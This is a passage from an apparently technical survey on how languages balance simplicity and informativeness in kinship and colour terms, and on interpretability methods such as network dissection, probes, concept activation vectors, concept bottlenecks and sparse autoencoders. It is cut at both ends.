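where the sum covers every relative with the same term. An English speaker who says "my grandmother" and is equally likely to mean either one leaves the listener 1 bit short. If the speaker mentions her mother's mother three times as often as her father's mother, the average shortfall is only 0.81 bits, because the listener can usually guess.

They measured simplicity by the smallest number of rules needed to define all the terms using basic concepts such as PARENT and FEMALE. For example, "mother" is defined as a female parent, and "grandmother" as the mother of a parent. The English system needs 15 rules. Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, needs 24, but it is more informative, so neither system is better in both respects. Most real systems were close to the best available combinations of simplicity and informativeness.

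This is impressive given the number of possible systems, but the number of rules depends on which concepts are treated as basic. If MOTHER and FATHER were basic instead of PARENT, "mother" would need no rule and "parent" would need one. This raises Goodman's question about which predicates are basic again. Kemp and Regier also used English and German texts to estimate how often people mention each relative, and applied the same estimates to every language.

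Explanations other than efficiency are also possible. Levinson (2012), commenting on the study, points out that social functions and descent from earlier cultures also shape kinship systems. Learning alone does not seem to produce the compromise between simplicity and informativeness. In three experiments with artificial languages, *Simple kinship systems are more learnable* found that learners' mistakes tended to make kinship systems simpler but less informative. The pressure to be informative must then come from something else, perhaps conversation.

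### The information bottleneck

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, measured both sides of the trade-off in bits, so they did not need a list of basic concepts. They used the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing data while keeping what matters about it. In their model, a naming system is efficient if it minimises

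*F* = *I*(*M*;*W*) − β*I*(*W*;*U*).

*U* is the state of the world, such as the colour the speaker wants to describe. *M* is the speaker's meaning, a set of probabilities for the possible states, and *W* is the word. Mutual information, written *I*, is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is the complexity of the system and the second is its accuracy. β is the weight given to each bit of accuracy relative to a bit of complexity.

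Suppose a speaker has two words for the four coloured shapes, needs to mention each object equally often, and judges colour correctly nine times in ten but shape only seven times in ten. When an object looks like a red circle, the speaker's meaning is the set of probabilities they give to the four possibilities: 0.63 for a red circle, 0.27 for a red square, 0.07 for a blue circle and 0.03 for a blue square.

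Before hearing a word, the listener considers all four objects equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the words are "red" and "blue", hearing "red" changes the probabilities to 0.45 for each red object and 0.05 for each blue one. About 1.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the accuracy is about 0.53 bits. The complexity is 1 bit, because the two words are equally common and the meaning always determines which one the speaker uses.

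The other two ways of sorting the objects into pairs have the same complexity, but their accuracy depends on how well the speaker sees.

| Two words | Accuracy with perfect judgement | With 10% colour errors and 30% shape errors | With 30% colour errors and 10% shape errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue | 1 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Circle, square | 1 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Matched, unmatched | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

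When the speaker makes no perceptual errors, all three pairings score the same, much as all pairs of objects are equally similar in Watanabe's theorem. Perceptual errors break the tie by making some objects easier to confuse than others, and the model's measure of similarity comes from these errors.

The value of β determines whether two words are better than one. A single word for everything has no complexity and no accuracy, so *F* is 0. With 10 per cent colour errors, the colour words give *F* = 1 − 0.53β, which is lower, and therefore better, only if β is above about 1.88. For slightly smaller values, the best system has blurred categories. At β = 1.7, strict use of the colour words scores 0.10, while a speaker who uses the wrong colour word one time in five scores −0.02, which is better than both strict use and a single word.

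The third ingredient is communicative need, or how often speakers have to mention each thing. Suppose the speaker judges both colour and shape correctly nine times in ten, and β is 2. Colour words and shape words then tie at −0.06. But if nine out of ten objects the speaker mentions are red, the score for colour words worsens to 0.05, because the listener could already guess the colour, while the score for shape words stays at −0.06.

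### How close languages come to the optimum

To apply the model to real languages, Zaslavsky and colleagues represented each chip's meaning as a probability distribution around its position in CIELAB. They compared English and the languages of the World Color Survey with the best systems they could find using the model. For each language, they chose the β that made it look most efficient. They then calculated its efficiency loss by subtracting the lowest possible *F* from the language's *F* and dividing the difference by β.

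In the main analysis, which left out 15 languages with too little data, the average loss was 0.18 bits and the average β was 1.03. At a β of 1 or less, the best system would have a single word, because a word cannot carry more information about the world than about the speaker's meaning. Accuracy therefore seems to carry only slightly more weight than simplicity in these languages. A model based on the earlier approach, which counts colour terms and predicts sharp borders, gave an average loss of 0.70.

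Zaslavsky and colleagues then compared each language with 39 rotated versions of itself. The real system was more efficient than every rotated one in 93 per cent of the languages. They had estimated communicative need from the colour names themselves, which might have favoured the unrotated systems, but the figure rose to 98 per cent when they assumed that people need to mention every chip equally often. The rotation test is good evidence that the borders fit human colour perception.

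The small average loss is weaker evidence. Zaslavsky and colleagues also generated 1,800 artificial systems, each with between 3 and 20 randomly placed, smoothly bounded categories. Their average loss was 0.33, which is worse than the average for real languages, but not by much. English had a loss of 0.42, worse than the average artificial system. This may be partly because the estimate of communicative need came mostly from languages with fewer colour terms. Still, a system can be close to the theoretical limit without having categories that resemble those of any language.

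### Changing the assumptions

Readers can use the study's supplement to check how much the preferred system depends on the assumptions. Besides efficiency loss, Zaslavsky and colleagues measured how much each language differed from the optimal system at that language's β. This measure is 0 for identical systems and 1 for unrelated ones.

| Assumption | Efficiency loss | Difference from the optimal system |
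|---|---|---|
| Main model | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Another colour space, CIELUV | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Less perceptual noise | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Much more perceptual noise | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Equal need for every chip | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Need based on the colours of objects in photographs | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Changing communicative need has the largest effect. With equal need, the loss rises only from 0.18 to 0.24, but the difference between the languages and the optimal systems more than doubles. The languages are the same in both analyses, so the optimal systems must have changed. Zaslavsky and colleagues conclude that their result is robust. The claim that languages are nearly efficient is robust, but the model's optimal categories are much less so.

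Need is also hard to measure separately from perception. Speakers communicate more precisely about warm colours than cool ones, and other researchers had explained this by a greater need to talk about warm-coloured objects. *Color Naming Reflects Both Perceptual Structure and Communicative Need* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) showed that the structure of colour perception could explain both the greater precision and the greater need.

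The colour space affects the order in which categories appear as β increases. A red category appears much earlier with CIELUV than with CIELAB. The CIELAB model also predicts that yellow is one of the first categories. However, languages with few colour terms have words for black, white and red but no dominant category for yellow. The same error occurs when every chip is equally needed, so Zaslavsky and colleagues attribute it to the irregular distribution of the chips in the colour space.

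Small changes in β also have large effects. In the analysis with CIELAB, the best value was 1.024 for Culina, an Amazonian language with four major colour terms, and 1.085 for English, which has eleven. At β = 1 the model puts all the chips in one category, and at 8,192, the highest value Zaslavsky and colleagues tried, it gives each chip its own category. They fitted β to each language after seeing its colour names, so the model does not predict how many categories a language should have. It describes a series of good systems, and something outside the model has to select one.

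Outside perception, even the meanings are hard to specify. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) notes that the information bottleneck can be applied to family terms, but that it is unclear how to estimate the cognitive limits that would make one relative hard to distinguish from another. A speaker who mentions an aunt usually knows exactly which relative they mean. If every meaning were that exact, the model would have no basis for grouping aunts with each other rather than with grandfathers, except how often people mention each relative.

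### Colour names from language models

Language models learn from human text, but nobody trains them to minimise *F*. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested whether the models' colour names are efficient anyway. They asked 39 models to name the same chips using English colour terms. Most models received each colour as red, green and blue values, and models that accept images also saw coloured squares.

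Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of Gemma 3 came close to the English system in both category borders and efficiency, but many models used simpler systems than English speakers do. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions generally did better, though Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did poorly. Two models produced categories more like those of World Color Survey languages with very few speakers than like those of English. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

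A model could match English just by imitating its training data, so Imel and Zaslavsky also used made-up words. They adapted an experiment from the 2013 paper *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, in which each person learned a few examples of an invented colour vocabulary and then named all the chips. Some of those answers became the next person's examples. After 13 rounds, vocabularies that had started out random resembled those of real languages. Imel and Zaslavsky replaced each person with a language model. The prompt described the colours only as "features" and did not mention colour.

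All four models that Imel and Zaslavsky tested this way made random vocabularies more efficient, usually within about four rounds. Gemini's final systems covered nearly the same range of complexity as human languages and were more efficient than those in the experiment with people. The other three models ended up with only a few broad categories, which fits the finding that learning alone favours simplicity. In an earlier simulation, described in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023), neural networks that communicated as well as learned from each other developed efficient colour names.

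The rotation test again helps to distinguish efficient systems from merely tidy ones. Rotating Gemini's final systems made them significantly less efficient, but the results for the other models were less conclusive. So only Gemini's category borders clearly fit human colour perception.

Imel and Zaslavsky interpret this as a bias towards efficient compression that goes beyond imitation. However, colours are often written as three numbers between 0 and 1, and Gemini may have recognised the numbers as colours. A second experiment, with circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them, makes this more plausible. Gemini struggled when the researchers described each circle with two numbers, and they suggest that it had probably never seen such numbers paired with circles. When they showed it pictures instead, it developed compact categories, but they did not measure how efficient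 those categories were.

The test also scores the models' words by distances in human colour perception. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave the models CIELAB coordinates, which reflect human perception better than red, green and blue values, even the best models failed to match English. Imel and Zaslavsky see this as a key difference between how models and people represent colour, although the models' unfamiliarity with the format could also explain it. If a model does represent colour similarity differently from people, a system that is efficient for people may not be efficient for the model.

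In other domains, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compared human categories with clusters derived from language models. The clusters scored as more efficient, so the score is not biased in favour of human vocabulary. To score the units inside a network, researchers would still have to supply the same three inputs. They could estimate need from frequencies in the training data. They could measure similarity by distances in activation space, but those distances depend on how they scale each neuron. They would also have to choose β without a set of existing words to fit it to.

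## Tests that look for chosen human concepts inside networks

Researchers can test one human concept at a time instead of scoring a whole system of categories. The methods differ in who supplies the concepts and what counts as finding one.

### Network dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared single neurons in image networks with a fixed list of 1,197 visual concepts. The list came from Broden, a dataset they built by merging several collections of labelled photographs. The list covers colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, and every concept on it corresponds to an English word.

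A neuron in these networks responds separately to each region of an image. For each neuron, Bau and colleagues marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the regions that showed each concept. They divided the area where the two overlapped by the total area they covered, and counted the neuron as a detector for that concept if the result was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, because if the neuron's regions and the concept's regions have the same total area, they need to overlap by only about 8 per cent. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

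If a neuron responds to something that isn't on the list of concepts, the method either finds no match or picks the label of something similar. In one case it produced "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

A fixed list can still reveal something about the network. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of a layer with 256 neurons, much as the four-object example replaced colour and shape with *u* and *v*. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, although the rotated layer contained the same information. The list was the same both times, so it cannot explain the fall by itself. The network's own axes matched human concepts better than random axes did. The rotated axes may still have followed patterns that were not on the list.

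### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe looks for concepts labelled in an annotated dataset, and it counts as finding one if it predicts the labels accurately on examples it has not seen. But a flexible probe can learn almost anything from a representation that preserves enough information about the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with ELMo, an early language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word had. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. The random tags follow no linguistic pattern, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

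| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally good at the real task, but the largest probe is nearly as good at the meaningless task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity. When selectivity is low, the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the network represents parts of speech, though the network may still represent them.

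The choice of measure also affects which layer seems to represent parts of speech better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

Later work questioned how to interpret selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74 per cent on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. A layer can also make random tags easier to learn if it makes each word's identity easy to read.

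Researchers still use control tasks, but now design them around more specific worries. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they had detected something besides position.

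### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that lets users define their own concepts. A user interested in stripes collects pictures of striped things, perhaps only 30, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

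Kim and colleagues then take pictures from a class such as "zebra" and check whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's output for that class. The concept's score is the fraction of pictures for which it would. Any set of pictures produces a vector, so they repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times. They count a concept as relevant only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

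Passing this test shows that a vector has a consistent effect, but not that it represents the concept the user intended. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the example photographs included suits and ties.

### "Dog" against cats and against cars

Users can also replace the random pictures with a contrast set of their choice, and this choice can matter a lot. Suppose a layer has one neuron that responds to fur and another to a long front, such as a muzzle or a car's bonnet. The average activations are (4, 3) for dogs, (4, 1) for cats and (0, 3) for cars.

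A simple way to fit a direction is to subtract the average of the contrast set from the average of the examples. With cats as the contrast set, the direction for "dog" is (4, 3) − (4, 1) = (0, 2). Dogs and cats have equally strong fur activations, which cancel, so this direction depends only on the long front. With cars as the contrast set, the direction is (4, 0), which depends only on fur and is at right angles to the first.

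To score an animal or car, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results. We classify it as a dog if its score is above a threshold halfway between the two averages.

| Contrast set | Direction | Dog | Cat | Car | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (0, 2) | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Cars | (4, 0) | 16 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Cats and cars, difference of averages | (2, 1) | 11 | 9 | 3 | 8.5 |
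| Cats and cars, widest gap | (1, 2) | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The probe trained to distinguish dogs from cats classifies the average car as a dog, and the probe trained to distinguish dogs from cars classifies the average cat as a dog. Neither result is a mistake on the task the probe was trained for. A linear probe needs only the properties that distinguish its two training sets, and those properties depend on which sets are compared.

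Even with both contrasts at once, the direction still depends on the fitting method. The difference of averages still classifies the cat as a dog. A classifier that maximizes the gap between the dog average and the other two averages finds a different direction and rejects both.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) compares these two kinds of method in simulations with two clusters of points. The direction from the separating classifier drifted as the clusters became noisier, and it also varied with the random seed. A method that looks for the direction along which the concept varies was stable. In the dog example, however, only the separating classifier sorts all three averages correctly.

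The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) reports that some researchers leave out the contrast set and average only the positive examples. For dogs, this gives (4, 3) whatever the other pictures show. But this is the same as comparing dogs with a state in which every activation is zero, which is another choice of contrast.

Using more random pictures makes a concept's vector more stable between runs, but the vector still depends on the collection from which the user draws those pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that a concept might score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random pictures. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that vectors for one concept can also be inconsistent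 between layers, overlap with vectors for related concepts, and depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

### Networks built around human concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to use chosen concepts, rather than searching for concepts in a finished network. One network graded arthritis in knee X-rays and had ten units for clinical concepts that radiologists use for the same task, such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 species of birds and had 112 units for attributes such as wing colour.

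A unit passes this test if it predicts its concept correctly on new images. The units for bird attributes were wrong about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for linear probes on an ordinary network. Users could also correct a unit's prediction, for example by marking an apparent bone spur as an artefact, and see how the grade changed.

However, the labels did not always describe the photograph. Because the bird annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half the crows had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. A unit could then match the label for a crow whose wings were hidden, as long as the network recognised the crow by its beak. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced such units back to the images and found that they did not correspond to anything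 meaningful there.

An accurate unit can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest. Its output is usually a number, so 0.8 and 0.9 may both mean "yes", and later layers can use the difference for something else. Researchers call this leakage. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a unit for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the network predict "male". Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly lower the network's accuracy.

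*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a precise definition of one kind, called task leakage:

*I*(*Ĉ*;*Y*) > *I*(*C*;*Y*).

Here *C* is the true concept, *Ĉ* is the network's representation of it, *Y* is the correct answer to the task, and *I* is mutual information, as in the information bottleneck. The representation leaks if it reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. So even when engineers assign a concept to a unit in advance, they do not fully control what the unit represents.

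### Explanations that change with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, started from neurons in the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, and looked for descriptions of them. For each neuron, they found the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a clear but misleading explanation of the neuron.

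Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Across four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of sets of random sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of the activation space. Each dataset occupies its own part of the space, and sentences close together in it tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along a direction may therefore come from one small neighbourhood and look alike, whatever the direction represents elsewhere.

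Even with a fixed list of concepts, a neuron's label can depend on the photographs used to test it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied network dissection to the same network twice, using two of the photograph collections in Broden. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. One was labelled a pool table detector with one collection and a horse detector with the other.

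Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The two vectors for a concept were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although most detected the concept well within their own collection. The angles are weaker evidence than the neuron labels because they depend on how each neuron is scaled, and two vectors can rely on different neurons that vary together.

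They advise testing a network on data similar to its training data. This is sensible if the aim is to explain how the network behaves on such data, but the explanation then depends on what data the engineers happened to collect.

Later researchers have tried to make explanations less dependent on one dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used a mixture of corpora and checked that the top examples for each neuron came from at least two of them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) propose checking a label by changing the unit's activation. If a unit represents baseball, raising its activation should make the model write about baseball. This is a better check than reading more examples, since a pattern that exists only in the example texts would probably fail it.

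### Räz's "airplane"

Bau and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars had learned the concept "airplane" without anyone teaching it. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, objects that this description requires human interpretation. People who look at the image regions that activate the relevant neuron see airplanes, but the network may be detecting shiny tubes with horizontal bars, which appear in the same regions.

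Räz relates this to Quine's argument that what people point at does not settle what their words refer to. Any limited set of examples fits several meanings, just as the emeralds examined so far fit both "green" and "grue". A fixed list creates another difficulty, because the best explanation on it may still be false if the true one is missing. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this the problem of the bad lot.

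Räz still sees some hope for the search. Networks seem to learn real relations between concepts, such as that cats and dogs both have fur. Concept activation vectors let users supply as many varied examples as they like, which narrows the range of possible meanings. Räz recommends combining methods with different weaknesses and testing them on artificial images in which researchers have labelled parts and textures as well as objects.

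The argument is right about the word "airplane", but it also applies to units that a sparse autoencoder extracts, which people usually name only after seeing what activates them. In a supervised test, researchers choose the interpretation first, and others can inspect the labelled pictures, the contrast set and the threshold. A critic who suspects that the neuron detects tubes can add pictures of metal pipes and repeat the test, and the "airplane" label may fail.

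Researchers with rival theories could accept such a test, which makes it neutral in the same limited way as Haspelmath's comparison meanings. But stating a criterion openly doesn't mean the network uses it, and researchers can't test for a concept they haven't thought of. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) describes a move away from fixed lists of concepts for this reason. Researchers increasingly ask a language model to describe what activates a unit, although the description can change with the prompt and the model that writes it.

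### Labelled directions against sparse autoencoders

If extracted units match a network's own divisions better than human labels do, they might also be more useful in practice. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open language model. The concepts came from published descriptions of existing sparse autoencoder latents, and the study used those latents as the extracted units. It fitted the labelled directions using 144 short texts per concept, half of which contained the concept.

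The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2. It combines a language model's ratings of whether the steered output includes the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
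| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen using the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Labelled directions detected concepts much better than latents chosen by their descriptions, but most of the gap disappeared when Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose the latent. This suggests that the autoencoders often had a suitable latent, but the descriptions led to the wrong choice. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on single words. Counting words, which doesn't require looking inside the network, worked almost as well as the best methods, so this is not a demanding test of what the network represents.

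The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but worse than the latents at steering. A concept can therefore have different directions for recognising it and for producing it, so a researcher looking for a concept's direction has to specify its purpose.

Other comparisons of concept detection also favour methods trained on labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in conditions where extracted units might help, such as scarce data, rare concepts and wrong labels. Adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes did not consistently improve the results.

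Later results on steering are more favorable to sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) reports that choosing latents by their effect on the output, instead of by the texts that activate them, closes most of the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts. Even without a selection step based on their effect on the output, these latents steered Gemma 2 nearly as well as LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights. They still did not steer as well as prompting.

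These latents had an advantage over those in AxBench because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each forum. Their result shows that some latents correspond well to human concepts, but not that every concept a researcher might choose has a good latent. They also relied on human labels to find these latents.

*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) shows that when a single latent does poorly, the information may still be present in the latents taken together. The network predicts protein structure, and the concepts are standard shapes that parts of a protein take. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, an ordinary probe scored 0.82 for strands and the best single latent scored 0.51. A probe on all the latents together recovered about 97 per cent of the ordinary probe's performance. The autoencoder had kept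 the information but divided it differently from the way biologists do.

All these comparisons score units against existing labels, so a latent that represents something unnamed cannot score well. A companion study of the same protein model found latents for functional patterns that were missing from SwissProt, a database of protein annotations. One latent responded to a histidine motif in the active part of certain enzymes.

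## Experiments that extract features without labels

A researcher who tests only for concepts chosen in advance would probably never have looked for the histidine latent in the protein model. Sparse autoencoders can find such latents, but which ones they find also depends on how researchers train them. Researchers can change one training choice at a time to see whether the same latents appear again.

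### How a sparse autoencoder learns its units

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a state *x* into a list of strengths *f*, one for each latent, and a decoder, which turns the strengths back into an approximate state *x̂*. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used,

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ) and *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d.

The columns of *W*_d are the directions in the dictionary, *W*ₑ contains the encoder's weights, and *b*_d and *b*ₑ are constants. Training starts from random weights and adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss

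*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λΣ*fᵢ*.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, so a larger λ makes fewer of them active but worsens the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every direction at 1 so that the autoencoder couldn't reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the latents weaker.

The penalty favours some divisions over others. In the four-object example, the red circle is at (1, 1). A dictionary with separate directions for red and circle uses two latents of strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A dictionary with a direction for red circles uses one latent of strength √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the state perfectly, so the loss favours the dictionary with a direction for each object.

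Many newer autoencoders control sparsity without this penalty. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* strongest latents for each input, and a BatchTopK autoencoder applies the same limit on average over a batch of inputs. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

Besides the type of autoencoder, researchers choose the dictionary size, the sparsity level (through λ or *k*), the text and the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

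Bricken and colleagues chose a fairly weak method because they worried that a more powerful algorithm, applied to the activations, might recover features that the network itself could not access.

### Larger dictionaries

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several specific latents often replace a general one. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. The larger dictionary may then have no latent for punctuation in general, even if that is the category that affects the network's behaviour.

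If splitting were the only change, a larger dictionary would be a more detailed version of a smaller one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries approach a canonical set of units, which they define as unique, complete and indivisible. They trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

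To test for completeness, they used a method they call stitching, which moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. The smaller autoencoder's reconstruction improves if a latent adds new information, and gets worse if the latent repeats information the smaller dictionary already covers, because the stitched autoencoder then counts it twice. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they treated a latent as new if its cosine similarity to every direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

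The autoencoder with 1,536 latents had 657 that were new compared with the one half its size. One of these new latents responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger autoencoder's was only 0.29 higher. The smaller autoencoder's set of latents was therefore incomplete. Each doubling of the number of latents reduced the average error, from 2.72 for the smallest autoencoder to 1.14 for the largest, so no size was clearly complete.

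Leask and colleagues tested whether latents could be divided further by training a meta-autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder whose inputs are the directions of another sparse autoencoder's latents. It had 2,304 units and used about four of them to describe each of 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein divided into units for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system divided into units for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, presumably because technology companies are based there. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's units, it picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time.

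The meta-autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the listed parts do not fully make up the "Einstein" latent. The parts might also change with the meta-autoencoder's size and sparsity level. The experiment shows that many latents can be divided, but it is weaker evidence that these parts are the right ones.

According to Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, the process ends with a separate direction for each ray of data, which is a set of states that differ only in strength. This is the best dictionary if the dictionary can be wide enough. For the four objects, it has one direction per object.

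### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also make a general latent unreliable without removing it. Suppose feature A is active in 30 per cent of inputs and feature B in 10 per cent, and B is active only when A is. A might be "starts with S" and B the word "short". A dictionary could have one latent for A and one for B, or one for "A without B" and one for "A with B".

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents: A, B | Active latents: "A without B", "A with B" |
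|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 10% | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly if the latent for "A with B" points along the sum of the two features' directions. Sparsity therefore favours the second dictionary, which is a partition in the strict sense. A penalty on total strength also favours it, but by a smaller margin. If the directions for A and B are perpendicular and each feature has strength 1, their sum has length √2, so the average total is 0.4 for the first dictionary and 0.34 for the second.

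In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested an autoencoder in a simulation with four features. It recovered all four when they were independent. When one feature occurred only with another, more general feature, the general feature's latent was inactive whenever the specific feature was active. They named this effect feature absorption.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a published collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. One latent activated on most tokens (words or parts of words) that begin with S, but not on "short", which had its own latent. The direction of the "short" latent had only a small component along the "starts with S" direction, but the latent activated so strongly that it still supplied about the usual amount of that component. Removing the "short" latent made the model much less likely to name the right first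 letter, but removing everything in the latent except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

Dorrell derives a more general rule: no latent in a loss-minimising dictionary activates only while another is active. Such a dictionary therefore cannot contain both a latent for base64 and a latent for ASCII within base64, even if the network represents both. So feature splitting is not evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

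Sparsity can also favour general features over specific ones. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" to mean that a direction for "fruit" replaces separate directions for "apple", "banana" and "pear". In its model, the general direction gives a lower loss once the weight on sparsity exceeds α²*k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of specific features active and α is the size of what distinguishes each from the general direction. If α is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two specific features and about 0.31 for five. The researcher sets the sparsity weight, and this choice partly determines whether the dictionary has a unit for fruit or for apples.

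*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes the idea that a specific feature absorbs a general one. One latent that absorbed "starts with S" was active on 4,379 tokens, but only 56 per cent of them began with *s*, so it did not represent a narrower version of that concept. The paper describes absorption as an overlap between two of the model's concepts, neither of which contains the other. It adds that researchers measure absorption against a human label.

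A latent has a gap only relative to some concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review that reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, similarly notes that calling a merged latent an error requires saying what the autoencoder was supposed to recover. But the experiment on "short" provides evidence beyond the label. The model used the "starts with S" component to name the first letter, so anyone who relied on the main latent would have missed something that affected the output.

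### Changing the random seed

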